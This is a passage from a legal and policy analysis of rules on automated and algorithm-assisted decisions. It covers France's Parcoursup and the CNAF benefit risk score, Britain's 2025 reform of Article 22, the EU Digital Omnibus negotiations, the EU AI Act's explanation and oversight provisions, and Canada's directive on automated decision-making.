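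## The French rules in practice: university places and benefit checks

France's Digital Republic Act has applied for nearly a decade to decisions that are not "solely" automated, so its record can help show whether a broader trigger gives people more than Article 22 does. Much of the evidence comes from Parcoursup, which allocates places in higher education, and from a risk score that helps the family benefits agency choose which households to check. In both cases, a public body uses an algorithm and a person is meant to make the final decision, which is the situation the Act was supposed to cover. But parliament exempted the most important part of Parcoursup from the Act's ordinary duties, and the benefits agency kept its current score secret until January 2026.

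### How Parcoursup ranks and matches applicants

Parcoursup is France's national website for undergraduate applications. The process has three stages, according to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the independent institution that protects users of French public services. Applicants register their choices, each institution ranks its applicants, and a national algorithm combines these rankings with the applicants' choices and sends out offers.

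The national algorithm applies each institution's ranking of applicants and does not assess their merits itself. If a course has 100 places and a student is 130th on its list, she gets an offer once 30 of the people above her have turned theirs down. Quotas, such as the one for students with grants, can change that order. Otherwise her chances depend on the institution's ranking, which often comes from a local tool that turns school marks into a score.

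Most institutions use a tool supplied by the ministry, but they can build their own. The one at Sciences Po Bordeaux considers how far a student's marks are above the class average, so an applicant with 14 out of 20 in a class that averages 10 does better than one with 15 in a class that averages 14. The tool also favours students with grants and those whose schools belong to a scheme for widening access.

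In 2023, students from that scheme made up 19% of the applicants the Bordeaux tool identified as eligible, compared with 3% under the ministry's tool. For students with grants, the shares were 12% and 5%. The designer called the formula "a sociological choice". That choice may well be a good one, but a rejected applicant would have good reason to want to know about it.

### The exception for local tools

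When parliament created the Parcoursup procedure in 2018, it added a rule to Article L.612-3 of the education code that exempts institutions' local tools from the Digital Republic Act's duties of notice, explanation and publication. The exemption is meant to keep the admissions committees' deliberations confidential. Rejected applicants can instead ask for the criteria and procedures used to examine applications, and for the educational reasons behind the decision. The institution does not have to tell them how its tool weighted their marks.

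The student union UNEF tested the rule by asking the University of the Antilles for its ranking procedures and source code. An administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand them over, but the Conseil d'État overturned that order on June 12, 2019. It held that the special rule replaced the general right of access to administrative documents. Only applicants could obtain information about the local procedures, and only in relation to their own applications, so the union had no right to that information.

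UNEF then challenged the rule itself. In decision 2020-834 QPC of April 3, 2020, the Constitutional Council recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, which it derived from the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. It accepted that parliament could protect the committees' deliberations. But it found that denying everyone except the applicants any information about the criteria, even after admissions had ended, would restrict the right too much. It therefore upheld the rule on the condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publishes the criteria it used to examine applications and, if it used algorithms, says to what extent.

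These reports can help next year's applicants and let journalists compare universities. But a rejected student cannot learn from them how the tool arrived at 812th place, or whether it used the wrong mark for mathematics. Confidentiality is a good reason to protect what committee members say about an applicant, though a weaker one to protect a formula that the committee applies to thousands of people. A university could reply that choosing the weights was itself the deliberation.

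The Constitutional Council also held that the decision on each application "cannot be based exclusively on an algorithm" and that the committee must assess its merits. The Defender of Rights doubts that committees always do this. In 2018, Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone, and committees have about a month. At five minutes per file, reading them would take more than 1,200 hours, or about eight people working full time for the month. A university could find eight people, but most committee members also teach. In 2019, a senator said that the algorithm at another Paris university, Paris Descartes, had screened out a significant share of applicants in the first ranking. The Defender concludes that human involvement was lacking for those applicants.

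If the committee never considered an applicant's file, the decision was solely automated and Article 22 should apply. But the applicant is unlikely to be able to prove this. The Act's duty to disclose the "degree" to which the algorithm contributed would have helped, but it does not apply to local tools.

### A zero that nobody questioned

The Defender's clearest case of nominal human involvement comes from Affelnet, the system that allocates pupils to upper secondary schools. Affelnet gives each pupil points for factors including school results, and a regional director of education assigns the places with the help of a committee. In 2021, one girl got none of her choices. Her parents, astonished given her marks, asked to see the information behind the decision and found that it showed 0.000 points for school assessments. The education authority then corrected the mistake.

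The authority said that a zero could mean a pupil had been absent or exempt. The Defender replied that this was so unusual that someone should have checked. The authority also sent no information about what the committee had done or advised, and the Defender concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic.

The Defender suspects that Affelnet makes decisions this way "on a massive scale", at least for some pupils. One complaint cannot establish that, but anyone who glanced at the file would probably have caught such an obvious error. It came to light because the parents knew their daughter had good marks. Parents of a pupil with average marks might have accepted a rejection caused by a smaller error.

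### How the benefits agency scores households

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees the local offices, known as CAFs, that pay family, housing and income support. Its model estimates how likely a household's file is to contain errors that led to an overpayment. An error is not necessarily fraud, since many people misunderstand a form or report a change late. According to CNAF (2026), controllers use this "decision-support algorithm" to find some of the files they check. They find others through anomalies in the agency's records and reports from partner organisations or third parties.

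CNAF says that it makes checks as comprehensive as possible, so a check can extend beyond whatever raised the household's score. If fluctuating wages raised it, for example, the controller may also examine the household's rent and who lives at the address.

CNAF replaced its 2018 model in January 2026. The new arrangement reflects a March 2025 reform under which the state fills in part of the quarterly income return that many claimants submit. Ethics committee minutes published by CNAF (2025) describe a plan to run two models until March 2027, one that uses the pre-filled figures and one that does not. Each month's score would combine the two, gradually giving more weight to the model that uses the pre-filled figures.

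According to the minutes, a household that reports in at least two quarterly returns that its income was €150 lower than the pre-filled figure is 2.9 times as likely to be among the files the model targets for checks. The committee heard that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, which explains why they are useful for prediction. But the state's figures are sometimes wrong too, and this indicator does not distinguish households that rightly correct them from those that are mistaken.

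Critics have focused on variables linked to poverty and disability. In 2024, Amnesty International said that the factors raising a person's score included low income, unemployment, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, spending much of one's income on rent, and working with a disability.

The agency could reasonably answer that these factors predict errors because of how the benefits work. Someone whose means-tested benefit changes with every payslip has more chances to make a mistake than someone on a steady salary who receives only child benefit. But the selection may still be unlawful, because French law prohibits discrimination based on disability, economic vulnerability and place of residence, among other grounds, and even an accurate score can concentrate checks on people protected on those grounds.

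### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations asked CNAF to stop scoring benefit claimants. When it did not reply, they treated its silence as a refusal and took the case to the Conseil d'État on October 15, 2024, with the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net as lead claimant. In the group's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), they argue, among other things, that the scoring breaches Article 22 and is indirect discrimination, an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

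Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. It also gave the Conseil d'État an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, according to the coalition, "recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects". If that description is accurate, CNAF would find it hard to dismiss the finding of its own researchers. The Defender of Rights has also submitted observations.

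On January 15, 2026, CNAF published the source code of its new model. Its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), presented this as part of a new commitment to transparency and ethics. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, the agency filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret.

The older model scored the households in the dispute, so the new code does not show how CNAF selected them. La Quadrature du Net (2026) requested the 2018 model on January 28 and had received no answer when it filed its last observations. The Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union that is also a claimant, said in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that written submissions would close at the end of January and that it expected a public hearing in the spring.

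### Is being selected for a check a decision?

Suppose a woman cleans offices for two employers and receives housing benefit. Her score puts her file on a controller's list. The controller finds that she has not declared €75 a month in child support, and the agency demands €900 for the past year.

CNAF describes the score as decision support, which implies that the algorithm only helped to choose the file. On this view, the demand is based on the undeclared child support, which a person discovered and verified. The claimant would owe the same €900 if a neighbour's tip had prompted the check.

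But another household with the same omission and a low score keeps its €900 because nobody checks. The woman's score may well have determined whether anyone found out that she owed money, though it did not determine how much. If people like her systematically get higher scores, they will repay a larger share of their overpayments than other people do, even if every demand is correct.

The wording of the French Act fits this situation badly. The repayment demand is an individual decision, but it is doubtful whether it was based even partly on the algorithm. The selection for a check does rest on the score, but the agency can call it a preparatory step rather than a decision. If a court accepts both arguments, the woman has no right to a notice at any stage, even though an algorithm selected her file for the check. The court in Cergy-Pontoise took a more generous view in 2022, but most courts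 have not followed it.

The more generous reading seems better where the agency would only have to give a notice and an explanation, because it can give both without reopening a correct demand.

The claimants want the scoring to stop, but the French Act can only get them information, so they rely on Article 22. They therefore have to identify a solely automated decision in the process. After the SCHUFA judgment, the obvious candidate is the score, if controllers draw strongly on it. In minutes that CNAF (2025) published, a working group of its ethics committee warned of "a real risk" that a court would treat the score as an automated decision if it proved decisive, even with a person involved.

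The claimants would also have to show a significant effect, and the Dutch data protection authority thinks an ordinary tax check normally has none. A comprehensive check of a household that depends on its benefits is more intrusive, and it may be repeated if the household's score stays high.

The working group added that CNAF would find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing households at random. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale proposed random selection for cases with no sign of fraud, regardless of income, family situation or benefits received. Random selection would spread the burden evenly but find fewer errors. If, say, 10% of all households had been overpaid, compared with 30% of those with high scores, 1,000 random checks would find 100 overpayments and 1,000 targeted ones would find 300. The targeted checks would also put 700 households, most of them probably poor,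 through inspections that found nothing.

CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports 29.2 million checks in 2025 and more than €508.8 million in detected fraud, up from €449.2 million. These totals cover every kind of check, so they do not measure how much the score contributed.

### Wording or enforcement?

The experience with Parcoursup and the benefits score is not evidence that France was wrong to leave out "solely". In both systems, people lost most of their access to explanations through exceptions that parliament wrote into the law. Elsewhere, the main problem appears to be weak enforcement, because public bodies have often neglected duties that are worded clearly enough.

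The secrecy exception has had a large effect on the benefits score. The CADA, the commission on access to documents, advised against releasing the model then in use because people could learn which files the agency targets and avoid detection, but it supported releasing the variables of models that CNAF no longer used. This compromise is sensible for researchers but little use to the woman with the €900 demand, whose time to appeal will probably run out before CNAF retires the model. CNAF's decision to publish its current code in 2026 suggests that the agency can operate with more openness than the CADA thought safe.

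The duty to publish the rules of the main algorithms is a clearer case of poor enforcement. The Defender of Rights cites observers who say it has been a "dead letter" since 2016, with a few exceptions. There is no penalty for ignoring it. The CADA also cannot force an agency to release a document, so a person whose request fails may have to go to court even after the CADA has agreed with them.

The Defender reports that some agencies also struggle to word the notice and decide what to include in an explanation, and that it is often unclear which member of staff is responsible. People who ask for an explanation do not always cite the relevant articles, so the official who opens the letter may not recognise it as a legal request. Private suppliers' intellectual property can prevent the release of source code, but agencies cannot use this excuse for most of the systems discussed here. According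 to Lanna, French public bodies design most of their algorithms themselves, including Parcoursup.

The extent of non-compliance is uncertain. The Defender gives no national figure for missing notices or for requests for explanations, and recommends that the government survey compliance with the publication duty. The Defender receives few complaints about algorithms, but that is weak evidence that the rules work, because people usually complain about the result rather than the process behind it.

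Espace de droits, a website supported by Amnesty International France's foundation and two other organisations, offers tools for requesting explanations and appealing against decisions by the benefits agency and other social services. The Defender wants public bodies to provide templates for such requests themselves, train staff to recognise them, and face a penalty if they do not publish their rules. The Defender also calls for a general right to an explanation of both partly and fully automated administrative decisions.

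The Defender recommends binding criteria for what an official must do before a decision counts as only partly automated. For example, the official might do the same task independently and then compare the results. The Conseil d'État suggested non-binding criteria in 2014 because it feared that systems presented as decision support were "almost always followed", but ten years later no government had adopted any.

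If France cannot agree on such criteria, the Defender suggests a test devised by the legal scholar Liane Huttner, based on the output instead of the official. If the output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision without further judgment, the rules for fully automated decisions apply. Affelnet's allocation of a pupil to a school would probably meet this test, whatever the committee did. The benefits risk score might meet it for the selection of her file, but would not for the €900 demand, because it does not show what anyone owes.

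Under this test, the girl's parents would not have to argue about what happened in a committee meeting they did not attend. But an agency whose officials carefully review every output would face the same restrictions as one whose officials review none. Those restrictions include the French ban on using sensitive data in fully automated decisions. Many social services need health data, for instance to assess disability benefits, so the Defender also asks whether the ban is still the right way to prevent discrimination.

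## Rewriting the threshold: Britain's 2025 Act and the EU's Digital Omnibus

The Defender of Rights wants France to specify what an official must do before a decision counts as only partly automated. Britain put a short definition into law in 2025, but the same reform lifted most of the restriction it applies to. Later that year, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's Article 22, but to a lesser extent.

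When Britain left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces that article with four new ones, numbered 22A to 22D. Parts of the section took effect on June 19, 2025, when the Act became law, and the rest on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. In *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes this reform, together with looser rules on reusing data for AI training, as the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

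### The four new articles

A decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The second condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, is unchanged. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

Article 22B keeps a ban on solely automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second applies if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bans solely automated decisions where the controller relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis the Act created for purposes such as preventing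 crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

Software can now take any other significant decision alone, as long as the controller has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The controller must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that add safeguards or declare that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations.

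| How the controller decides | Before February 5, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, without sensitive data | Prohibited without a contractual need, an authorising law or explicit consent | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Software alone, with sensitive data | Prohibited without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Still prohibited, with similar exceptions |
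| An employee approves every result unread | Same as software alone, according to regulators' guidance | Same as software alone, according to the Act |
| An employee really considers each case | No special protection | No special protection |

Before the reform, a British council in the housing-benefit example needed a statute authorising automation before its software could refuse the first applicant. Its ordinary public task is now probably enough, unless the refusal rests partly on information such as a disability recorded on the form. That exception could matter a good deal, because many benefit claims contain health information. The second applicant had no rights under Article 22 and has none under the new articles, because an official really considered the file.

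### A definition that catches rubber-stamping

The idea that a token reviewer does not count is old, but it used to rest on guidance. It is now in the British statute, which should help people in court if nobody read their files.

The instruction about profiling supports the same conclusion. If an official's screen shows only a score, the official has little to go on except the profile, and it is hard to call the involvement meaningful. The instruction is also similar to the question in the SCHUFA judgment, which was how strongly the outcome depends on the score. But in Britain that dependence is one factor among several, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for it.

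The new articles also contain no rule on who must prove what the reviewer did. A rejected applicant who suspects that nobody opened the file still has to dispute the controller's description of its own procedure, as Uber's drivers did.

For the intelligence services, the Act uses a much weaker test. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence officer who could have stopped a decision but approved it unread therefore takes it outside the rule, whereas a council clerk who did the same would not. The drafters evidently knew how to write a test that counts unread approval as human involvement, but they did not apply it to anyone else.

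The general definition applies to police forces, but for them it covers only adverse effects. Forces can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation by telling a suspect about the decision. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Other agencies that score people in secret could learn from this rule, since it ensures that someone reviews the case even if the person affected does not know there is anything to contest.

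### The price of a real reviewer

The reform also changes what a controller gains by employing a reviewer. Suppose software recommends rejecting 1,000 job applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. Before rejecting anyone, the employer could have someone read each application for five minutes, or click "confirm" after ten seconds on each. Or it could let the software reject everyone, then spend half an hour on each of the 30 people who object, five of whom were wrongly rejected. The figures are invented, but the comparison does not depend on their exact size.

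| Procedure | Staff time | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review before rejection | 83 hours | 20 of 50 |
| A click on every rejection | 3 hours | 1 of 50 |
| Software alone, with a review for those who object | 15 hours | 4 of 50 |

Under the old rule, an employer that could not use any of the exceptions needed a person to decide. Careful review took 83 hours. Clicking to approve the system's decisions took three, but a regulator might not have accepted that as human decision-making. Under the new rule, clicking makes no legal difference, because the employer owes applicants the same safeguards either way. But the employer no longer needs the careful review either, so it can automate the rejections and deal with the objections.

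The reform helps applicants whose rejections a reviewer would otherwise have approved with a click, because they learn that software rejected them and a person will listen if they object. Applicants who would have had a careful review are worse off, since objections would correct as many mistakes as that review only if 25 of the 50 wrongly rejected applicants came forward. Edwards and Veale doubted that many people use even the ordinary right to see their data. The effect of the reform therefore depends on how much of the human review in Britain was careful before 2026.

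A controller that keeps a careful human reviewer still avoids the duties in Article 22C, but it now has less incentive to keep one. Without a reviewer, it must offer safeguards that perhaps few people will use, whereas before 2026 it was often banned from automating the decision.

The law firm Travers Smith reports in *UK's data protection reforms take effect* that the government considered the old rules too complex and argued that automation makes decisions faster and more consistent. The government wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles while keeping safeguards against unfairness and discrimination. Some of the experimental evidence supports this. In Sele and Chugunova's study, letting people intervene made the final decisions less accurate, and a rule that pushes employers to add human intervention of that kind does not help applicants. But the Colorado social workers, who had information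 the software lacked, made better decisions with a score, and a law that permits full automation does not distinguish between the two situations.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules for consultation on March 31, 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton attributes the new guidance to the Act and the rapid spread of AI systems. What the ICO expects of a reviewer will matter a lot, since the Act does not say how long a review should take or what the reviewer should see.

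LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report that London's office for technology in local government produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review determines whether a decision is solely automated and can also be a duty in itself. Many of the AI-assisted decisions that public bodies make outside the new articles will still need human review and transparency under wider data protection law or other public-sector rules. A tenant refused by a council official may therefore have some protection, but will have to look for it across several sets of rules.

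### What the Commission proposed for Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it covers the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. Legislators dealt with the AI Act's deadlines separately, and that part is already in force.

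Article 22 currently gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision, with three exceptions. Among other changes, the Commission's version reworded this right as a permission to make such decisions in those three cases.

The Commission's more important change would let a company use the exception for contracts even if a person could have taken the decision. The exception covers decisions "necessary" for a contract, a word the Article 29 Working Party reads narrowly. When an Austrian mobile phone operator refused CK a contract for €10 a month, an employee could presumably have looked at her record, which makes it difficult for the operator to argue that software had to decide alone. Under the change, that would not count against the operator. CK would keep the safeguards that apply now.

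The Commission's main argument was legal certainty, and it has some force. With enough staff, a company could have a person take almost any decision, so the exception would rarely apply under a strict reading of "necessary". A company that wants to automate has to guess how much inconvenience a regulator will accept as necessity. Industry groups also argue, in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, that overlapping and fragmented digital rules create unnecessary costs and hamper innovation. But this is an argument for the whole package, and it is hard to tell how much of the €5 billion, if any, would come from Article 22.

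European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the change could let companies justify automated decisions more easily wherever there is a contract. This matters because the company usually designs the application process, and the customer cannot choose to have a person decide. A jobseeker or borrower who dislikes the procedure can only apply elsewhere, where the procedure may be the same.

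The EU proposal was narrower than the British reform. It would have changed little for a benefits office, which has no contract with its claimants and would still have needed a statute or their consent. The UK Act removed that requirement for public bodies and companies, except where the decision involves sensitive data or a recognised legitimate interest.

### The Council takes the change out and puts part of it back

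National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, whose presidency rotates every six months. The first compromise draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated February 20 and, according to EDRi, deleted the amendment to Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed this as a step in the right direction but warned that other parts of the package were still dangerous.

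In April the presidency reinstated the deleted amendment in a milder form because several governments had asked for a compromise, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new text kept the right not to face a solely automated decision and left the GDPR's exceptions unchanged. It moved the Commission's point about contracts to Recital 38, which explains that an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a person could also take it.

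The recital became more specific in the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). It says that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take, but should choose the least intrusive option if several automated solutions would work equally well. The recital therefore calls for comparing automated solutions with each other, whereas the Working Party's reading also allows comparing them with a human decision-maker.

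This would give companies much of what the Commission offered them, but on weaker legal ground, because recitals, unlike articles, do not bind courts. A judge could still rule that an operator with idle staff and a €10 contract did not need to let software decide alone, though the recital would make that ruling harder to justify.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package on February 10. The presidency said it had considered the opinion further before drafting the April text, but it attributed the wording of Article 22 to the governments' requests.

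In June the presidency left Article 22 and Recital 38 as they were. Its note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists 17 ways the draft would simplify data protection and cookie rules. The list does not include the change to automated decisions, so the presidency does not seem to have regarded it as a major saving. The presidency also complained that the lack of an impact assessment had made the whole proposal harder to examine. That complaint is fair for Article 22 in particular, because legislators need some estimate of what a looser contract exception would save and how many people it would affect.

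Some governments thought the drafts had become too cautious. Denmark wrote in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it could accept each change on its own, but together they left little simplification. At the end of June, Germany, Denmark and six other countries asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article by the Czech industry association AAVIT.

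The governments agreed on their negotiating mandate on October 21, 2026, under the Irish presidency. The mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In June, the presidency refused to add a disputed article on using personal data to develop AI without consent, but the mandate contains one, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. The mandate may also depart from the June draft's wording of Article 22.

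### Parliament has not decided

The European Parliament must agree with the Council before the Omnibus can become law. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. It largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions in an earlier draft from the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

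The draft report may still change, and the political groups were still far apart in early October, as Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission would follow, so Article 22 will probably keep its present wording for some time.

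Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* scores them by whether they would raise or lower protection. It counts 248 amendments from the European People's Party, the largest group, that would lower protection and 24 that would raise it. For the Greens, it counts 8 that would lower it and 25 that would raise it. The site calls some members "privacy offenders", so its scores reflect a campaigner's view, and they cover the whole package, not just Article 22. Still, they suggest that a stronger Article 22 would face considerable opposition.

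### Nobody's draft reaches the second applicant

The UK Act, the Commission's proposal and the Council's drafts up to June 2026 all keep the word "solely" or an equivalent, but they differ on how freely software may decide alone. None would give new rights to someone whom an official refused after genuinely considering both the file and the score. One of Parliament's thousand amendments might, but the June draft is known for preserving safeguards on automated decisions, which is a different aim from adding rights for people refused by an official.

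Even critics of the Omnibus mostly defended the existing threshold. EDRi recommended rejecting any reopening of Article 22. This is understandable, because legislators who reopen an article can also weaken it. But it means campaigners spent their effort protecting a rule that leaves out most decision support.

EDRi went slightly further on a neighbouring provision of the Omnibus, which would let some controllers with simple customer relationships skip part of the information they must normally give people. EDRi wanted the full duty to inform to apply whenever the processing involves profiling, whoever makes the final decision. Customers would then at least learn about the profile, but not how it affected the decision, and they would gain no right to have the decision reviewed.

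In Britain, ministers could extend the protection without a new Act. Under Article 22D, they could declare that there is no meaningful human involvement if, for example, the reviewer sees only a score, or if decisions follow the score in nearly every case. The second rule would cover some decisions by officials who read every file carefully, and a controller might challenge it for that reason. Ministers could also use the same power to declare that a brief check is enough.

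## Wider wording in the EU AI Act, Canada, California and Colorado

Some other rules cover decisions like the second housing applicant's, in which an official really considered the file. The EU's AI Act and Canada's directive for federal departments use wide wording, although an exemption in the AI Act can narrow its scope. California's privacy agency proposed wide wording too, but later dropped it. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before that law ever applied.

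### An explanation of decisions made with AI

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists these systems by use, in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. It includes software that scores borrowers or assesses whether someone qualifies for public benefits.

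The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations using AI systems, explains, the organisation using the system must provide this explanation, not the developer, even when a human is involved in the decision.

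If the council's software is on the list, the second housing applicant could therefore ask how the score affected the refusal without first showing what the official did, which is an advantage over Article 22. But Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a review of the decision, and it is less specific than the French decree, which requires disclosure of the data, the weights and the individual calculation.

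However, the Act covers only AI systems, which infer how to produce their outputs, so a formula whose rules people wrote by hand normally falls outside it. A points system like the one in the French letter to the family would probably not count. It is unclear whether AMAS, the Austrian jobseeker system, would count, because it used fairly simple regression.

The list of uses is also exhaustive, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm. No entry mentions child protection, so a municipality could argue that choosing which families to investigate is different from deciding who qualifies for a benefit or service. If a court agreed, the mother in the teacher's call would have no right under Article 86, even if the score had determined the outcome.

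### Oversight as a duty

Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can interpret an output, stay aware of automation bias and override the result. Organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

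In draft guidelines published for consultation in May 2026, the European Commission concluded that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The classification depends on the purpose the developer intends for the system. A company that sells software for scoring CVs cannot make it low-risk by writing in the manual that a recruiter must check every score. An employer that pays someone to click "confirm" therefore does not change the system's classification under the AI Act, although it could argue under Article 22 of the GDPR that the decision was not solely automated.

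### The exemption for tools that do not influence the outcome

Article 6(3) raises the threshold question again. As quoted by LexBlog, it exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from an imaginary benefits office.

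| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming letters by subject |
| It improves the result of work a person has already completed | Correcting the grammar of a refusal letter |
| It detects decision patterns or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Showing afterwards that one official refuses far more claims than colleagues do |
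| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translating an applicant's documents |

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, and credit scores, fraud scores and predictions of a jobseeker's chances are all forms of profiling. The developer of a tool like SCHUFA's therefore cannot avoid the Act by arguing that somebody else makes the decision.

Tools that handle files without rating anyone are the difficult cases. Suppose a council buys a language model to condense each 40-page benefit application to one page, which the developer calls a preparatory task. One applicant explains on page 31 why a payslip is missing, but the summary omits this, and an official who has read only the summary refuses the claim for lack of evidence. The official took the decision and the software never assessed the applicant, yet a better summary would probably have led to a different result.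 Binns and Veale raised this concern about the early steps of a decision, and this form of it has become common since then.

The draft guidelines would make the exemption fairly hard to claim. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they call for a narrow reading of all four conditions. They also treat linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a developer could not claim the exemption by splitting a product into parts that look harmless separately.

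But the human's role matters again at this stage. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the nature and degree of human involvement may support an argument that a system has only a limited or preparatory function. If the manual told officials to read every application in full and use the summary as an index, the developer would have a much better case for the exemption, though the council's officials might still read only the summary.

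The developer assesses all this itself before selling the system, and has an obvious interest in the result. It must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, shortened the database entry. The developer must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its reasons. The regulation describes the shorter entry as more proportionate, and national authorities can still request the full assessment.

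If an applicant asks for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act and the council replies that its summarising tool is exempt, the applicant has to show that software they have never seen materially influenced the outcome. Uber's drivers faced much the same problem.

### When the duties apply

The amending regulation, which the EU's legislators signed on July 8, 2026, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. Its main stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were missing and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of the requested standards, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

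| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the Act, formally including Article 86 |
| December 2, 2027 | The classification rules and main duties for Annex III systems, including human oversight |
| August 2, 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

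It is unclear whether the Article 86 right to an explanation applies yet. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, but Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. An organisation that receives a request today could argue that no Annex III system yet counts as high-risk in law. The person making the request could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators postponed many other provisions and would have postponed this one too if they had wanted to. Both arguments are reasonable, so anyone refused a loan this winter would be unwise to rely on the right.

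The Act leaves a bigger gap for older systems. If a private company's system is on the market before December 2, 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the European Union, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If a bank buys a scoring system in 2029 that the developer first sold in 2027, the customers it rejects might have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Credit models need regular retraining, so the size of this gap will depend largely on whether courts treat retraining as a significant change.

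### Canada: more duties where more is at stake

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that either assists or replaces an official's judgment. Before a federal department puts such a system into use, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about the system and its effects, and publish the results. It must also tell people about the system before the decision.

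The assessment places each system on one of four levels, depending on how serious its decisions are and how hard they are to reverse. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where duties such as outside review are also stricter.

Under Article 22, the human's role in a decision determines whether a person gets the article's safeguards. Canada separates the question of which systems are covered from the question of what safeguards they need. Its scheme covers software that only assists an official, so a department cannot avoid the rules by adding one. The department's duties, including whether a human must make the decision, depend on how much is at stake. A single threshold handles these differences badly, because avoiding errors in a deportation case calls for more care than avoiding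 them in a minor permit.

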